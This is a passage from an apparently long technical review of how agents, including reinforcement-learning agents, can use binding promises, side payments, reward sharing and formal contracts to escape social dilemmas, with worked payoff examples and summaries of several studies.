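Geffner and colleagues first consider a vote to cancel promises, called a rollback. After seeing all the promises, each player votes to keep or void them. A single vote against voids them all, and the players then play the original game. In one equilibrium, player 1 promises to pay 6 if both choose B, both vote to keep the promise, and they get 4 and 3. If player 1 promises anything else, both vote to cancel and then choose A. The same construction works for any finite game and any number of players. It can reach every division of the largest joint reward that is better for everyone than some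 equilibrium of the original game.

The vote protects the helper's starting payoff but doesn't guarantee it a good share. Suppose player 1 binds itself to B and promises 3.1. The helper would get 0.1 by keeping the promises and 0 by cancelling them, so it would vote to keep them if its vote decided the outcome. The helper can hold out for 3 in equilibrium only because player 1 is also expected to vote against its own low offer, so the helper's vote doesn't affect the outcome.

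Geffner and colleagues think a power to nullify other people's binding contracts is usually unrealistic. It is easier to imagine on a platform where every promise remains a draft until everyone approves it. But promises made off the platform would also need everyone's approval, since player 1 could otherwise bind itself to B in a separate contract with an outsider.

### Promises in small steps

Their main proposal needs no power to cancel. It spreads the promises over many rounds:

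1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a fixed cap per outcome in each round. It can promise the money to another player or promise to destroy it.
2. Everyone sees the new promises, which are now binding.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they go back to step 1. Otherwise the promising ends.
4. The players choose their actions, and all the promises made so far apply.

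With a cap of 1, player 1 promises the helper another unit in each of six rounds if both choose B. The payoffs from both choosing B change from (10, −3) to (9, −2), (8, −1), (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2) and finally (4, 3). The players then stop and choose B. If either player departs from this plan, both stop at once and choose A.

The threat to choose A works only if both players choosing A is still an equilibrium after any single round of promises. A player who switches to B alone loses 2, so a promise of 1 can't make switching worthwhile. A cap of 3 would be too high, because Player 1 could promise to pay 3 if both choose A. That would leave it with −3 in that case and commit it to B. In the same round, it could promise the helper just over 1 for choosing B and end up with almost 9.

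Unanimous consent prevents player 1 from getting there over several rounds, because the helper can end the process after one suspicious promise, while A is still safe. Geffner and colleagues call the fallback a punishment equilibrium because it gives each player less than the plan does, and neither can do better by changing only its own action. They compare the process to disarmament talks, where each side gives up a few weapons at a time so that neither is exposed to a sudden attack.

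The punishment is less convincing because it hurts both players. Suppose player 1 stops after four rounds, when both choosing B would give 6 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Under the plan, both now choose A and get nothing. This is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone, but if they could still talk, both would do better by agreeing on B. Player 1 would then get 6 instead of 4, so if it expects that agreement, it has a reason to stop early.

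### Which games the theorem covers

The main theorem starts from a Nash equilibrium σ of any finite game. Write uᵢ(σ) for player i's payoff in that equilibrium and w for the largest joint reward in the game. Choose any target payoffs x₁, …, xₙ such that

x₁ + … + xₙ = w, and xᵢ > uᵢ(σ) for every player i.

If σ is non-degenerate, then for some cap the staged game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly these payoffs. In the public-goods game, for example, the players can divide the 4 units in any way that leaves both with more than 0.

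An equilibrium is non-degenerate, roughly, if small changes to the payoffs can't destroy it. Each player must do strictly worse with any action it doesn't use than with those it does. If players randomise, the equations that make them indifferent between the actions they use must also have a unique solution. Most equilibria are non-degenerate, but the one at A, A in the following game is not.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
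|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

The players would like to move from A, A to C, C, which gives the largest joint reward. But if player 2 chooses A, player 1 gets 5 from either A or B, so player 1 can promise to destroy a tiny amount if both choose A, and to pay player 2 a tiny amount if player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. If player 2 makes no promises of its own, B is then the best choice for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 1 ends the promising, both choose B, and player 2 gets 2 instead of 5. No cap is small enough to prevent this. If A, A gave each player 5.5, a cap below 0.25 would be enough, because each player would then get strictly more from A than from B when the other chooses A.

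Geffner and colleagues also prove that players who can only destroy money can reach any outcome that is strictly better for everybody than the starting equilibrium. In the public-goods game, each player could promise to destroy money if it holds back while the other contributes, and gradually raise the amount until holding back no longer benefits it. This doesn't work for one-sided help, because the helper loses by helping unless somebody pays it.

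Even when payments are allowed, raising the promised payment in small steps does little for the helper in the dataset example. Once B has promised slightly more than 4, A does better by sending the data, so B can stop there and keep nearly the whole surplus. An equal split requires a stranger sequence, in which B first promises A 3 units even if A keeps the data, and only then raises the payment for sending it to 7. If B stopped partway, A would keep the data and collect the 3 units. This makes the equal split an equilibrium, but few agents would open a negotiation by promising to pay even if the other side refuses to help.

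The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks, and it is also larger for games with more players, more actions or larger payoffs. Geffner and colleagues give no practical formula for the cap. One could extract a safe value from their proof, but they expect it to be far smaller than most games need. They assume that every player knows all the payoffs, and they leave private information as an open problem.

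### What the first mover gains

Another way to avoid conflicting promises is to let one player commit first. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to an action and to the payments it will make under each outcome. The other players see this commitment and respond to it, but cannot veto it.

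With one follower, who breaks ties in the leader's favour, the best commitment to a definite action is easy to find. To get the response it wants, the leader has to make up whatever the follower loses by not choosing its own favourite response. The leader's payoff is therefore

joint reward − the most the follower could get, without payment, against the leader's action.

In the dataset example, B therefore gets 6 − 0 = 6. In the public-goods game, Row gets 3 − 0 = 3 by holding back and paying Column to contribute. In the game with the reluctant helper, player 1 gets 7 − (−2) = 9 by committing to B.

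These are the same solo payoffs that made simultaneous promises unstable. When players commit in sequence, the payoffs no longer clash, because only one player gets to use its power. But the leader can still be tempted to choose an action that weakens the follower, even if this lowers the joint reward. The result is efficient when the leader's action doesn't affect what the follower could get without being paid, as in the dataset example.

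A leader can sometimes gain more by randomising. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the leader plays Bottom, the follower plays Middle, and they get 0 and 2. Suppose the leader instead commits to playing Top a third of the time and Bottom otherwise, and promises to pay the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. All three columns then give the follower an average of 2/3, so it plays Left, and the leader averages 1/3. Neither randomising nor paying alone would give the leader a positive payoff. The follower loses much more than the leader gains, so their joint reward falls from 2 to 1.

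Finding the best commitment can be computationally hard. With two players and known payoffs, a computer can do it efficiently. With three players, of whom only the leader can commit, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as games grow. It is NP-hard even if the leader has just one action, because the leader still has to predict which equilibrium the other two will play. If all three commit in turn, the problem can be solved efficiently when they commit to definite actions, but it is NP-hard when they can randomise.

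In the tractable case, the leader's best plan may include a threat. If the second player disobeys, the leader will pay the third player a very large amount to do whatever hurts the second player most. The second player obeys, so the leader never has to make that payment.

The problem gets easier if the leader can privately recommend an action to each follower and pay those who follow the advice. The best commitment can then be computed efficiently for any number of players, as long as their payoffs are known. When the follower's preferences are private, the problem is hard again, even with two players and a leader who has only one action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this by showing that a method for solving it would also solve a pricing problem known to be hard, in which a shop sets prices for a customer who wants one item and whose tastes it doesn't know.

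### Will the players find the efficient equilibrium?

Most of these results show that an efficient equilibrium exists, but the same rules may also allow bad ones. Geffner and colleagues warn that the promising stage of their own protocol may create new inefficient equilibria. They add that the sequences of promises may be too intricate for agents to discover, and that agents may disagree about how to divide the gains.

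They reply that their proofs specify which promises to make, so agents don't have to discover them. The agents could agree in advance on a default division, such as an equal split of the surplus. Any new bad equilibria can't be much worse than the original ones, because any player can end the process after the first small promises. They concede that this doesn't guarantee convergence, but cite evidence that rational players tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their incentives are aligned.

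Charness and colleagues' experiment with students only partly supports that reply. When the students made offers large enough, in theory, to make mutual cooperation possible but not so large as to prevent it, both players cooperated in 54%, 60% and 29% of cases in the three games. In the first two games, subgame-perfect reasoning rules out mutual defection after such offers, but few people would work through the several steps of that argument in a laboratory. The third game, in which the students cooperated least, has an equilibrium with mutual defection even after many of these offers. The pattern changed little as the students gained experience over 25 rounds.

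Whether agents use an agreement at all may also depend on the cost of reaching it. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studied this with an evolutionary model, in which prior agreements with compensation for breaking them produced substantial cooperation when the cost of arranging them stayed within certain limits. A protocol that needs hundreds of small promises would have to keep the cost of each one very low.

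## How much reward has to be promised?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma contract described at the start, each player promised 1.5 and never had to pay it. The difference between the amounts promised and paid depends on who pays and on whether the payments are tied to particular actions or to the agents' earnings.

### Promises that never come due

In *K-Implementation*, first published in 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outside party that wants to influence a game it doesn't control. The party can only promise the players money in certain outcomes, and they trust it to pay. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone.

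In their example, two agents each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. An agent gets 6 if it has the fast provider to itself and 4 if it has the slow one to itself. If both pick the same provider, its speed halves, so each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. They do best by splitting up, but each would rather have the fast provider, so both may choose it. The outside party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose fast, and agent 2 the same payment if both choose slow.

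| | Agent 2 chooses fast | Agent 2 chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses fast | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 chooses slow | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Fast is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and slow is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. So agent 1 chooses fast, agent 2 chooses slow, and the outside party owes nothing. As in the file-format game, this outcome was already one of two Nash equilibria, but the agents no longer have to guess which one to expect.

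Monderer and Tennenholtz also derive the lowest price of making any chosen outcome z dominant:

k(z) = sum over players i of the largest value of [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)].

Here uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) is what player i gets from action xᵢ while everyone else sticks to z. The price is the most each player could gain by being the only one to depart from z, summed over the players. These gains are all zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium, so an outsider can make any Nash equilibrium, but no other outcome, dominant for free.

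The free outcomes include some lotteries. In the example, agent 1 always gets the better provider, which agent 2 might resent. The outsider could instead toss a coin, privately tell each agent which provider to use, and promise a large sum to any agent that follows its instruction when the other doesn't. Each agent then does best by following its instruction, with an expected payoff of 5, and the outsider still pays nothing.

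### When the cost can't be zero

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator, so an outsider has to pay each of them 1, or 2 in total. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises the players' joint reward from the game from 2 to 4, so the outsider spends as much as it adds. In the dataset example, the outsider only has to cover A's cost of 4, because B gains nothing by departing from the plan.

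The players' own contract cost them nothing when they cooperated, because they had agreed to pay only for defecting. An outsider that can only hand out money has to pay them every time they cooperate.

Li, Zhang and Zardini (2026), in *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems*, apply the formula to a city that wants a robotaxi operator and a transit operator to run the services that are best for the public. The robotaxi operator doesn't bear the full cost of the congestion it causes, so the city's plan is not an equilibrium. The city must pay each operator what that operator could gain by departing from the plan. Those gains are hard to calculate because this requires finding each operator's most profitable alternative prices, routes or timetables, but Li and colleagues computed tight bounds on the payment for a model of Manhattan.

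Sometimes no payment is large enough. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe a player who privately learns which of two situations it is in, and who should choose Up in the first and Down in the second. The outsider sees only the action, so it has to offer the same payments in both situations. When the opponent takes one of its actions, the payment for Up must exceed the payment for Down by at least 7 in the first situation, but the payment for Down must exceed the payment for Up by at least 1 in the second. No pair of payments meets both requirements, even though the target is an equilibrium.

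Promises that nobody expects to pay also carry risks. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention collusion, system failures and rival payers. In the service-provider example, the two agents get 10 between them by splitting up but 16 if both choose fast and collect the promised 10, so they will do that if they can share money. The outsider could have avoided this by promising just over 1 to agent 1 and just over 4 to agent 2. These smaller promises are enough to make the same actions dominant, and colluding would then bring in only a little over 7 or 8. They also limit what the outsider pays if an agent picks the wrong provider by accident.

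Agents that are still learning make such mistakes all the time. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study agents that play a game repeatedly and, over time, do at least as well on average as their best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. They prove that no fixed total budget can steer such agents if play goes on long enough, though the average payment per round can shrink towards zero. In one-shot games repeated T times, a fixed cap on each round's payment is enough, and the average payment falls in proportion to T^(−1/4). When each round is a game of several moves and the payer sees only the moves actually made, the cap has to grow with the length of play, and the average payment falls more slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/8).

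In that work, the payer knows the agents' rewards. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) drops this assumption, and the payer instead learns about the rewards from how agents respond to its offers. The average payment over T rounds still falls, at a rate of roughly T^(−1/8). This is slow. Ignoring constants, T^(−1/8) is still about 0.32 after 10,000 rounds, in a game where rewards range from 0 to 1.

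### Sharing reward

Agents without a rich outsider can give each other a stake in what they earn. In the scheme that Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call reward exchange, every agent binds itself before play to keep a share s of its reward and to split the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i ends up with

rᵢ′ = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperating is still each agent's best choice, whatever the others do. When s* is high, agents need only a small stake in each other's success.

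If player 2 cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, player 1 gets 2s + 2(1 − s) = 2 by cooperating and 3s by defecting, so it cooperates if s is at most 2/3. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 3(1 − s) by cooperating and s + (1 − s) = 1 by defecting, so it again cooperates if s is at most 2/3.

| Actions (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Each keeps 2/3 | Each keeps 3/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
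| cooperate, cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| cooperate, defect | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| defect, cooperate | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1.8, 1.2 |
| defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

At exactly two thirds, both players are indifferent. If they keep any less, cooperating is strictly better.

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose a cooperator gives the others c in total, and a defector gets d for itself. In the game above, c is 2 and d is 1. By cooperating, an agent gives up the part of d it would have kept, s × d, and gains its share of what the others receive, c(1 − s)/(n − 1). Setting the two equal gives

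s* = c / (c + d(n − 1)).

With c = 2 and d = 1, each agent can keep half of its reward in a group of three, but only 18% in a group of ten. As the group grows, each agent receives a smaller share of any other agent's reward, so everyone has to share more.

Reward exchange can also make one-sided help worthwhile if the agents share losses as well as gains. In the dataset example, A sends the data and both agents gain by signing when s is between 2/7 and 5/7. At one half, each gets 3, the same division as the coco value. If only B shares its reward, A needs more than 40% of B's 10 units to gain. Similarly, on the asymmetric board, a share above one fifteenth of P-Blue's final score compensates for one covered tile.

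### Directing the shares

Equal sharing is wasteful when agents affect some of the others more than the rest. Willis and colleagues therefore let each agent promise a different share to each of the others. A transfer matrix lists these shares: the entry tᵢⱼ is the fraction of agent i's reward that goes to agent j, and tᵢᵢ is what agent i keeps. A computer then solves a linear program, which is a standard kind of optimisation problem:

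- make the smallest of the kept shares tᵢᵢ as large as possible;
- let every entry lie between 0 and 1 and every row add up to 1;
- for every agent and every combination of the others' actions, make cooperating at least as good as defecting after the transfers.

One example is a ring of three players in which player 1 can help player 2, player 2 can help player 3, and player 3 can help player 1. Each player either defects and gets 1, or cooperates and gives 3 to the next player. With equal sharing, each can keep at most 3/5 of its own reward and still have reason to cooperate. The linear program finds an arrangement that lets them keep more.

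| | Goes to player 1 | Goes to player 2 | Goes to player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's reward | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Player 2's reward | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Player 3's reward | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Each player gives a quarter of its reward to the player who can help it and nothing to the other. If player 1 defects, it keeps 3/4 of the extra 1 but loses a quarter of the 3 that player 2 would have received, which is also 3/4, so it gains nothing. Players can keep three quarters of their reward in a ring of any size, whereas with equal sharing, players in a ring of ten could keep only a quarter. In a three-player game with no simple pattern in the payoffs, directing the shares raises the smallest share any player keeps from 36.4% to 48.7%.

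When players have different payoffs, the program minimizes the largest share of reward that any player must give away. This can leave other players with reward that they don't need to give away but can't safely keep. In a two-player example, mutual cooperation pays Row 9 and Column 3. Row would get just under 12 by defecting on a cooperator, and Column would get 4 by doing the same. Each can keep half of its own reward. Column has to give Row the other half, but Row needs to give Column only 1/18 of its reward. That leaves 4 of Row's 9 units, and if Row kept them too, it would want to defect again.

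Row could give all 4 to Column, and both would end up with 6. Row might object, since it originally earned three times as much as Column. Willis and colleagues suggest an imaginary extra player, the "lawyer", who collects the surplus and pays it out only to players who cooperated. Paying 2 to each would leave Row with 8 and Column with 4. Paying 3 to Row and 1 to Column would restore the original 9 and 3. The program ranks these divisions equally, so the players still have to bargain over them.

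The method slows down as players are added, because the number of conditions to check roughly doubles with each one. On a laptop, the program took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen. Some agents also won't want to sign. In Chicken, for example, a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects more from going straight than from any agreement to share.

### Games played over many steps

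In most real problems, agents act many times, and their actions now change what is available later. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of their reward agents can keep in three such games from Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly when fewer apples are left nearby and never regrow in an empty patch. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only while a river is clean enough, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms that reward only the eater, mushrooms that reward everyone, and mushrooms that reward everyone except the eater. Eating a fourth kind destroys mushrooms of the first kind.

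These games have too many strategies to check one by one, so Willis and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error. They first trained the agents to maximise only their own reward, adding players gradually. Then they lowered the share of reward that each agent kept, step by step, as training continued. This test is demanding because the agents have to abandon the selfish habits they start with. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best result at any share.

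In Commons Harvest, the average total reward over five training runs was 295 when agents kept a third of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the self-interest level lies between these shares. An agent that keeps 29% gives about 12% to each of the other six. In Clean Up, the total was 4,173 at 29% and 4,613 at 25%, which puts the level between 25% and 29%. One Clean Up agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its entire reward came from what the other agents gave it.

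In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the kinds that reward everyone. The total was highest when one of the five agents behaved selfishly. Although the game looks like a social dilemma, it is not one by the definition Willis and colleagues use.

These estimates describe what one learning method achieved, and the best possible play may differ. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents collected less in total, even after learning to cooperate, than a single trained agent did alone. When Willis and colleagues trained agents without first teaching them selfish habits, the agents learned to cooperate more slowly, but did so while keeping slightly more than the estimated level.

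*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests reward exchange in nine environments, most of them adapted from Melting Pot. It measures sharing by the ratio of what an agent gains when another agent receives a unit of reward to what it gains when it receives the unit itself. This ratio is 0 without sharing and 1 when all agents have the same reward. For Clean Up, the best ratio was 0.5, which matches the 25% that Willis and colleagues found with seven agents. The average return at that ratio was 1,780, against 970 with a fully common reward. When every agent receives the same reward, it is hard for any of them to learn which of its own actions helped.

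The two studies agree less well on harvesting. Willis and colleagues' estimate for Commons Harvest corresponds to a ratio of 0.4, but in Guo and colleagues' open version, a ratio of 0.5 gave a return of 283, compared with 420 for a common reward. The maps and training differ, so a share that works in one version of a game may fail in another. The required amount also varies widely between games. A ratio of 0.25 was enough in a mining game, while a gift-exchange game needed a fully common reward.

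### Shares or payments for particular actions

Agents that pay for actions must specify which actions earn payment and how much each earns. That is easy for a single delivery of data, but a full contract for a long game would need a payment for every combination of actions in every state. Willis and colleagues consider this a serious burden. Wyse and colleagues point out that earlier contracts for learning agents avoided it by letting the agents bargain over just one parameter of a fixed contract. Equal sharing also needs only one number, while a full transfer matrix for seven agents needs 42. But finding the right numbers takes either a complete table of payoffs or a great deal of training.

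The two kinds of contract also require different evidence. Under an action payment, an enforcer has to check that A sent the data. Under a share, it has to find out how much B earned from the data, and B profits by underreporting. The lawyer in the two-player example needs both kinds of evidence because it divides rewards according to who cooperated.

When agents share their rewards, reward changes hands even if everyone cooperates. Two players who each keep 3/5 of their reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma each give away 0.8 and get 0.8 back, whereas a fine for defecting is collected only if someone defects. This makes little difference between equals, but an agent that keeps only 29% of every apple has less reason to pick apples. A payment for a particular action doesn't change the agent's other incentives, but it rewards only help that someone listed in advance, while a share can reward any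 kind of help, including cleaning the river full-time.

Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could share part of their profits, because quotas don't change each nation's incentive to overfish. The nations would then have to open their accounts to one another, which may be harder to agree on than counting each nation's catch.

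## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn to sign useful contracts?

A reinforcement-learning agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives a numerical reward after each step. Over many rounds of practice, called episodes, it comes to favour the actions that brought it more reward. It has to find a good deal by chance and then see enough of the results to learn that the deal increases its reward, whereas the players in a theorem work out in advance where a promise will lead.

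### Gifts without commitment

The simplest way to let learning agents pay each other is to add an action that gives another agent some reward. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) tested this with ten agents in Harvest, an apple-picking world like Commons Harvest. Each agent also had a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. A gift was worth one apple and was split equally among the agents within range. Under one rule, the giver lost what it gave. Under two others, it gave from a separate budget that it couldn't use for itself. This budget either started at 40 or grew by 1 for every two apples the agent picked.

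Agents that could not give gifts went through a long slump, roughly from episode 1,500 to 3,500, in which greedy picking destroyed the supply of apples. They recovered by shooting each other often enough to limit the number of pickers. Agents with gift budgets had the same slump. Agents that gave gifts out of their own reward had only a small dip and reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes before the rest.

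Generosity explains little of this. Training makes agents try random actions, so they sometimes gave by accident. Under the rule where a gift reduced the giver's own reward, it did so only if another agent was in range, and the giver could avoid the loss by shooting whoever stood in front of it. Agents under that rule therefore learned to aim early and already had the skill when they needed to reduce the number of pickers. Lupu and Precup believe the gifts also encouraged some restraint, because these agents turned greedy more slowly in a test with both beams switched off. They still turned greedy, and by the end of training agents under all three rules had practically stopped giving. Each agent does best by accepting gifts and making none, and the agents couldn't tell each other apart, so they couldn't single out those who never gave back.

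Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that gifts die out in any game played once. Suppose each of N players chooses an ordinary action and a gift gᵢ, which the other players share equally. Player i's payoff is then

uᵢ(s) − gᵢ + (sum of the others' gifts) / (N − 1),

where uᵢ(s) is its payoff in the original game. Whatever the others do, player i gains gᵢ by cutting its own gift to zero. So nobody gives anything in equilibrium, and what remains is the original game with its original equilibria. Wang and colleagues state this for players who don't randomise, but the reasoning also covers those who do, since no equilibrium strategy ever uses an action that is always worse than another.

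Gifting therefore can't bring about cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma or the dataset deal, where the only equilibrium is the bad one. It can at most help agents choose among equilibria that already exist. Wang and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, in which two players get 2 each if both hunt a stag, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. Both players hunting is an equilibrium, and so is both foraging, but hunting is risky. In the −6 version, a player does better on average by hunting only if the other player hunts with a probability above 7/8.

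The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with everybody hunting. Gifts were worth 10.

| Version | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone gives −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone gives −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone gives −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |

Wang and colleagues explain the gains by saying that early gifts offset the risk of hunting alone. This explanation is incomplete because the players choose at the same moment. A gift arrives whether or not the recipient hunts, so it can't make hunting look better than foraging. Giving does lower the giver's own reward, which affects how the giver learns, and as in Harvest, this may explain the gains. Even so, about four in five of the two-player runs with gifts ended in foraging.

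### Incentives that take learning into account

A payment can change the recipient's choice only if it depends on what the recipient does. Even then, an ordinary learner has trouble discovering that paying is worthwhile. The recipient may need many episodes to change its behavior, but the payer's learning rule connects a payment only with rewards later in the same episode. Within that episode, the payment only lowers the payer's reward, so the payer learns to stop paying.

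Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that get around this. Each has a policy, which chooses its actions, and a separate incentive function, which sets what it pays each of the others for what they have just done. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and collect rewards from the game and from each other.
2. Each agent updates its policy in light of those rewards.
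3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function so that its payments would have pushed the others' updates in a direction that earns it more from the game, after subtracting what the payments cost.

They tested the method on the Escape Room, where an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door that opens only if another agent pulls a lever, which gives the puller a reward of -1. The best possible total is 9 for two agents, or 8 for three when two of them have to pull. Agents using the method came close to both totals. Ordinary learners without payments got negative totals. Ordinary learners with a giving action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

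The method also worked in a two-agent version of Cleanup, the river-cleaning game. One agent specialised in cleaning, and the other picked almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a central learner trained to maximise joint reward. Late in training, however, the apple picker's incentive function also assigned payment to firing the cleaning beam and missing the waste. The cleaner had stopped missing by then, so the function had probably stopped distinguishing hits from misses for lack of recent examples.

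Each agent has to observe or estimate what the others see, do and earn, and it has to know that they learn by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues showed that agents can estimate the others' policies from their behaviour, though this slowed learning in the Escape Room. Recipients can't refuse a payment, and the payer can change its terms in the next episode.

A test with the Prisoner's Dilemma showed that the missing veto matters. Two agents that can both pay provably learn to cooperate. But when Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could pay with an ordinary learner that couldn't, the first agent paid the other to cooperate and then defected. Their joint reward was close to −3, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them −2. The same manoeuvre undermines promises in Jackson and Wilkie's public-goods game, though with these payoffs it doesn't help the payer. Yang and colleagues leave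 open how to keep an agent from using incentives to exploit others.

### Contracts between learning agents

Contracts add the consent and commitment that these methods lack. Willis and colleagues credit Hughes and colleagues with showing that learning agents do better when they can sign contracts about their joint actions. Those contracts didn't include payments, which are needed when only one agent helps the other. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* added payments.

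The paper describes the agents' world as a Markov game. At every step the world is in some state s, the agents choose a joint action a, and each agent i receives a reward Rᵢ(s, a). A contract θ assigns every agent a transfer θᵢ(s, a), which is positive if the agent receives reward and negative if it pays. The transfers sum to zero. Before the game starts, the agents go through three steps:

1. One agent proposes a contract from a given set, called the contract space.
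2. Each of the others accepts or rejects it.
3. If all accept, they play with rewards Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a). If anyone rejects it, they play the original game.

No agent can withdraw once play has begun, and the transfers happen automatically. The agents still choose their own actions at every step, so the contract works only by changing the rewards for those actions.

### Why every equilibrium is efficient

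The central theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the largest possible joint reward if the contract space is rich enough and every agent can observe the full state. This is a stronger guarantee than most of the negotiation rules considered earlier provide, since those make an efficient equilibrium possible but don't rule out inefficient ones.

The proof idea is that a proposer who can collect the gains from efficiency will never leave any on the table. Let W be the largest joint reward and oᵢ agent i's outside option. The proposer can offer a contract with two parts. One part fines any agent that departs from the efficient plan, by more than the agent could gain from departing. The other adjusts everyone's total so that each agent except the proposer ends up with oᵢ + ε, where ε is a tiny bonus. An agent whose answer decides the matter gets oᵢ + ε by accepting and oᵢ by rejecting,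 so it accepts. With n agents, the proposer is left with

W − (sum of the others' outside options) − (n − 1)ε.

Now suppose there were an equilibrium with a joint reward J smaller than W. The others must get at least their outside options in it, since each of them could have said no. The proposer therefore gets at most

J − (sum of the others' outside options).

If (n − 1)ε is smaller than W − J, the proposer does better by switching to the contract just described, so the supposed equilibrium is not an equilibrium.

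In the dataset example, W is 6 and both outside options are 0. If B proposes, it can offer A 4.01 for the data and keep 5.99. A cannot keep the data in any equilibrium, because B would then be passing up a deal that A would sign.

"Rich enough" is a strong condition because the contract space has to include fines for every profitable departure, and the enforcer has to see the departure. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) weaken this condition in the journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, showing that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare even when the space falls short of the ideal and agents see only part of the state. The designer of a contract space still faces a trade-off, since a larger space contains better contracts but gives agents that learn by trial and error more contracts to search through.

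### What the guarantee costs

The proposer keeps the whole surplus because the others need only a tiny bonus to prefer signing, and in equilibrium that bonus is zero. If A proposed in the dataset example, it could charge almost 10 for the data and leave B with nearly nothing.

This happens even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a contract with only one term, a fine of 1.5, gave each player −1. If contracts could include more terms, player 1 could add that player 2 must pay it 1 if both cooperate. Player 2 would then get −2, no worse than without a contract, and player 1 would get 0. The joint reward is −2 under either contract. Richer contracts may therefore raise the total while leaving one signatory worse off than a simpler contract would. Choosing the proposer at random would make the division fair on average, though still uneven in any single deal.

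The theorem also requires a single proposer. When two or more agents can propose contracts, the outcome can be inefficient because each can try to commit the others to terms that favor itself. Simultaneous promises can cause a similar failure in Jackson and Wilkie's model. Agents with different owners would have to agree on who proposes before they could agree on a contract.

### Teaching agents what a contract is worth

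The theorem describes agents that foresee the consequences of signing, which a learning agent cannot do at first. In plain training, agents learn to propose, accept and play under contracts all at once. This failed in the harder tasks because a contract that pays for cleaning, for example, is worth signing only if some agent has already learned to clean for payment. Until then the contract looks useless, so agents learn to reject it and get no practice playing under it.

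Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this circularity with a two-phase method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA). In the first phase, the training program imposes contracts drawn at random from the contract space, and the agents learn how to play under them. Each agent receives the contract as part of its input, so a single policy learns to respond to many different sets of rewards. In the second phase, the agents keep these skills and learn which contracts to propose and accept. Because they already know how to play under a contract, they can judge a proposal by the rewards it brings them.

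The first phase suspends the consent that the theory relies on, which is harmless in a simulator. Independent owners in a real market couldn't easily do the same. They would need a shared practice environment, or agents that had already encountered similar contracts elsewhere.

### Five tasks

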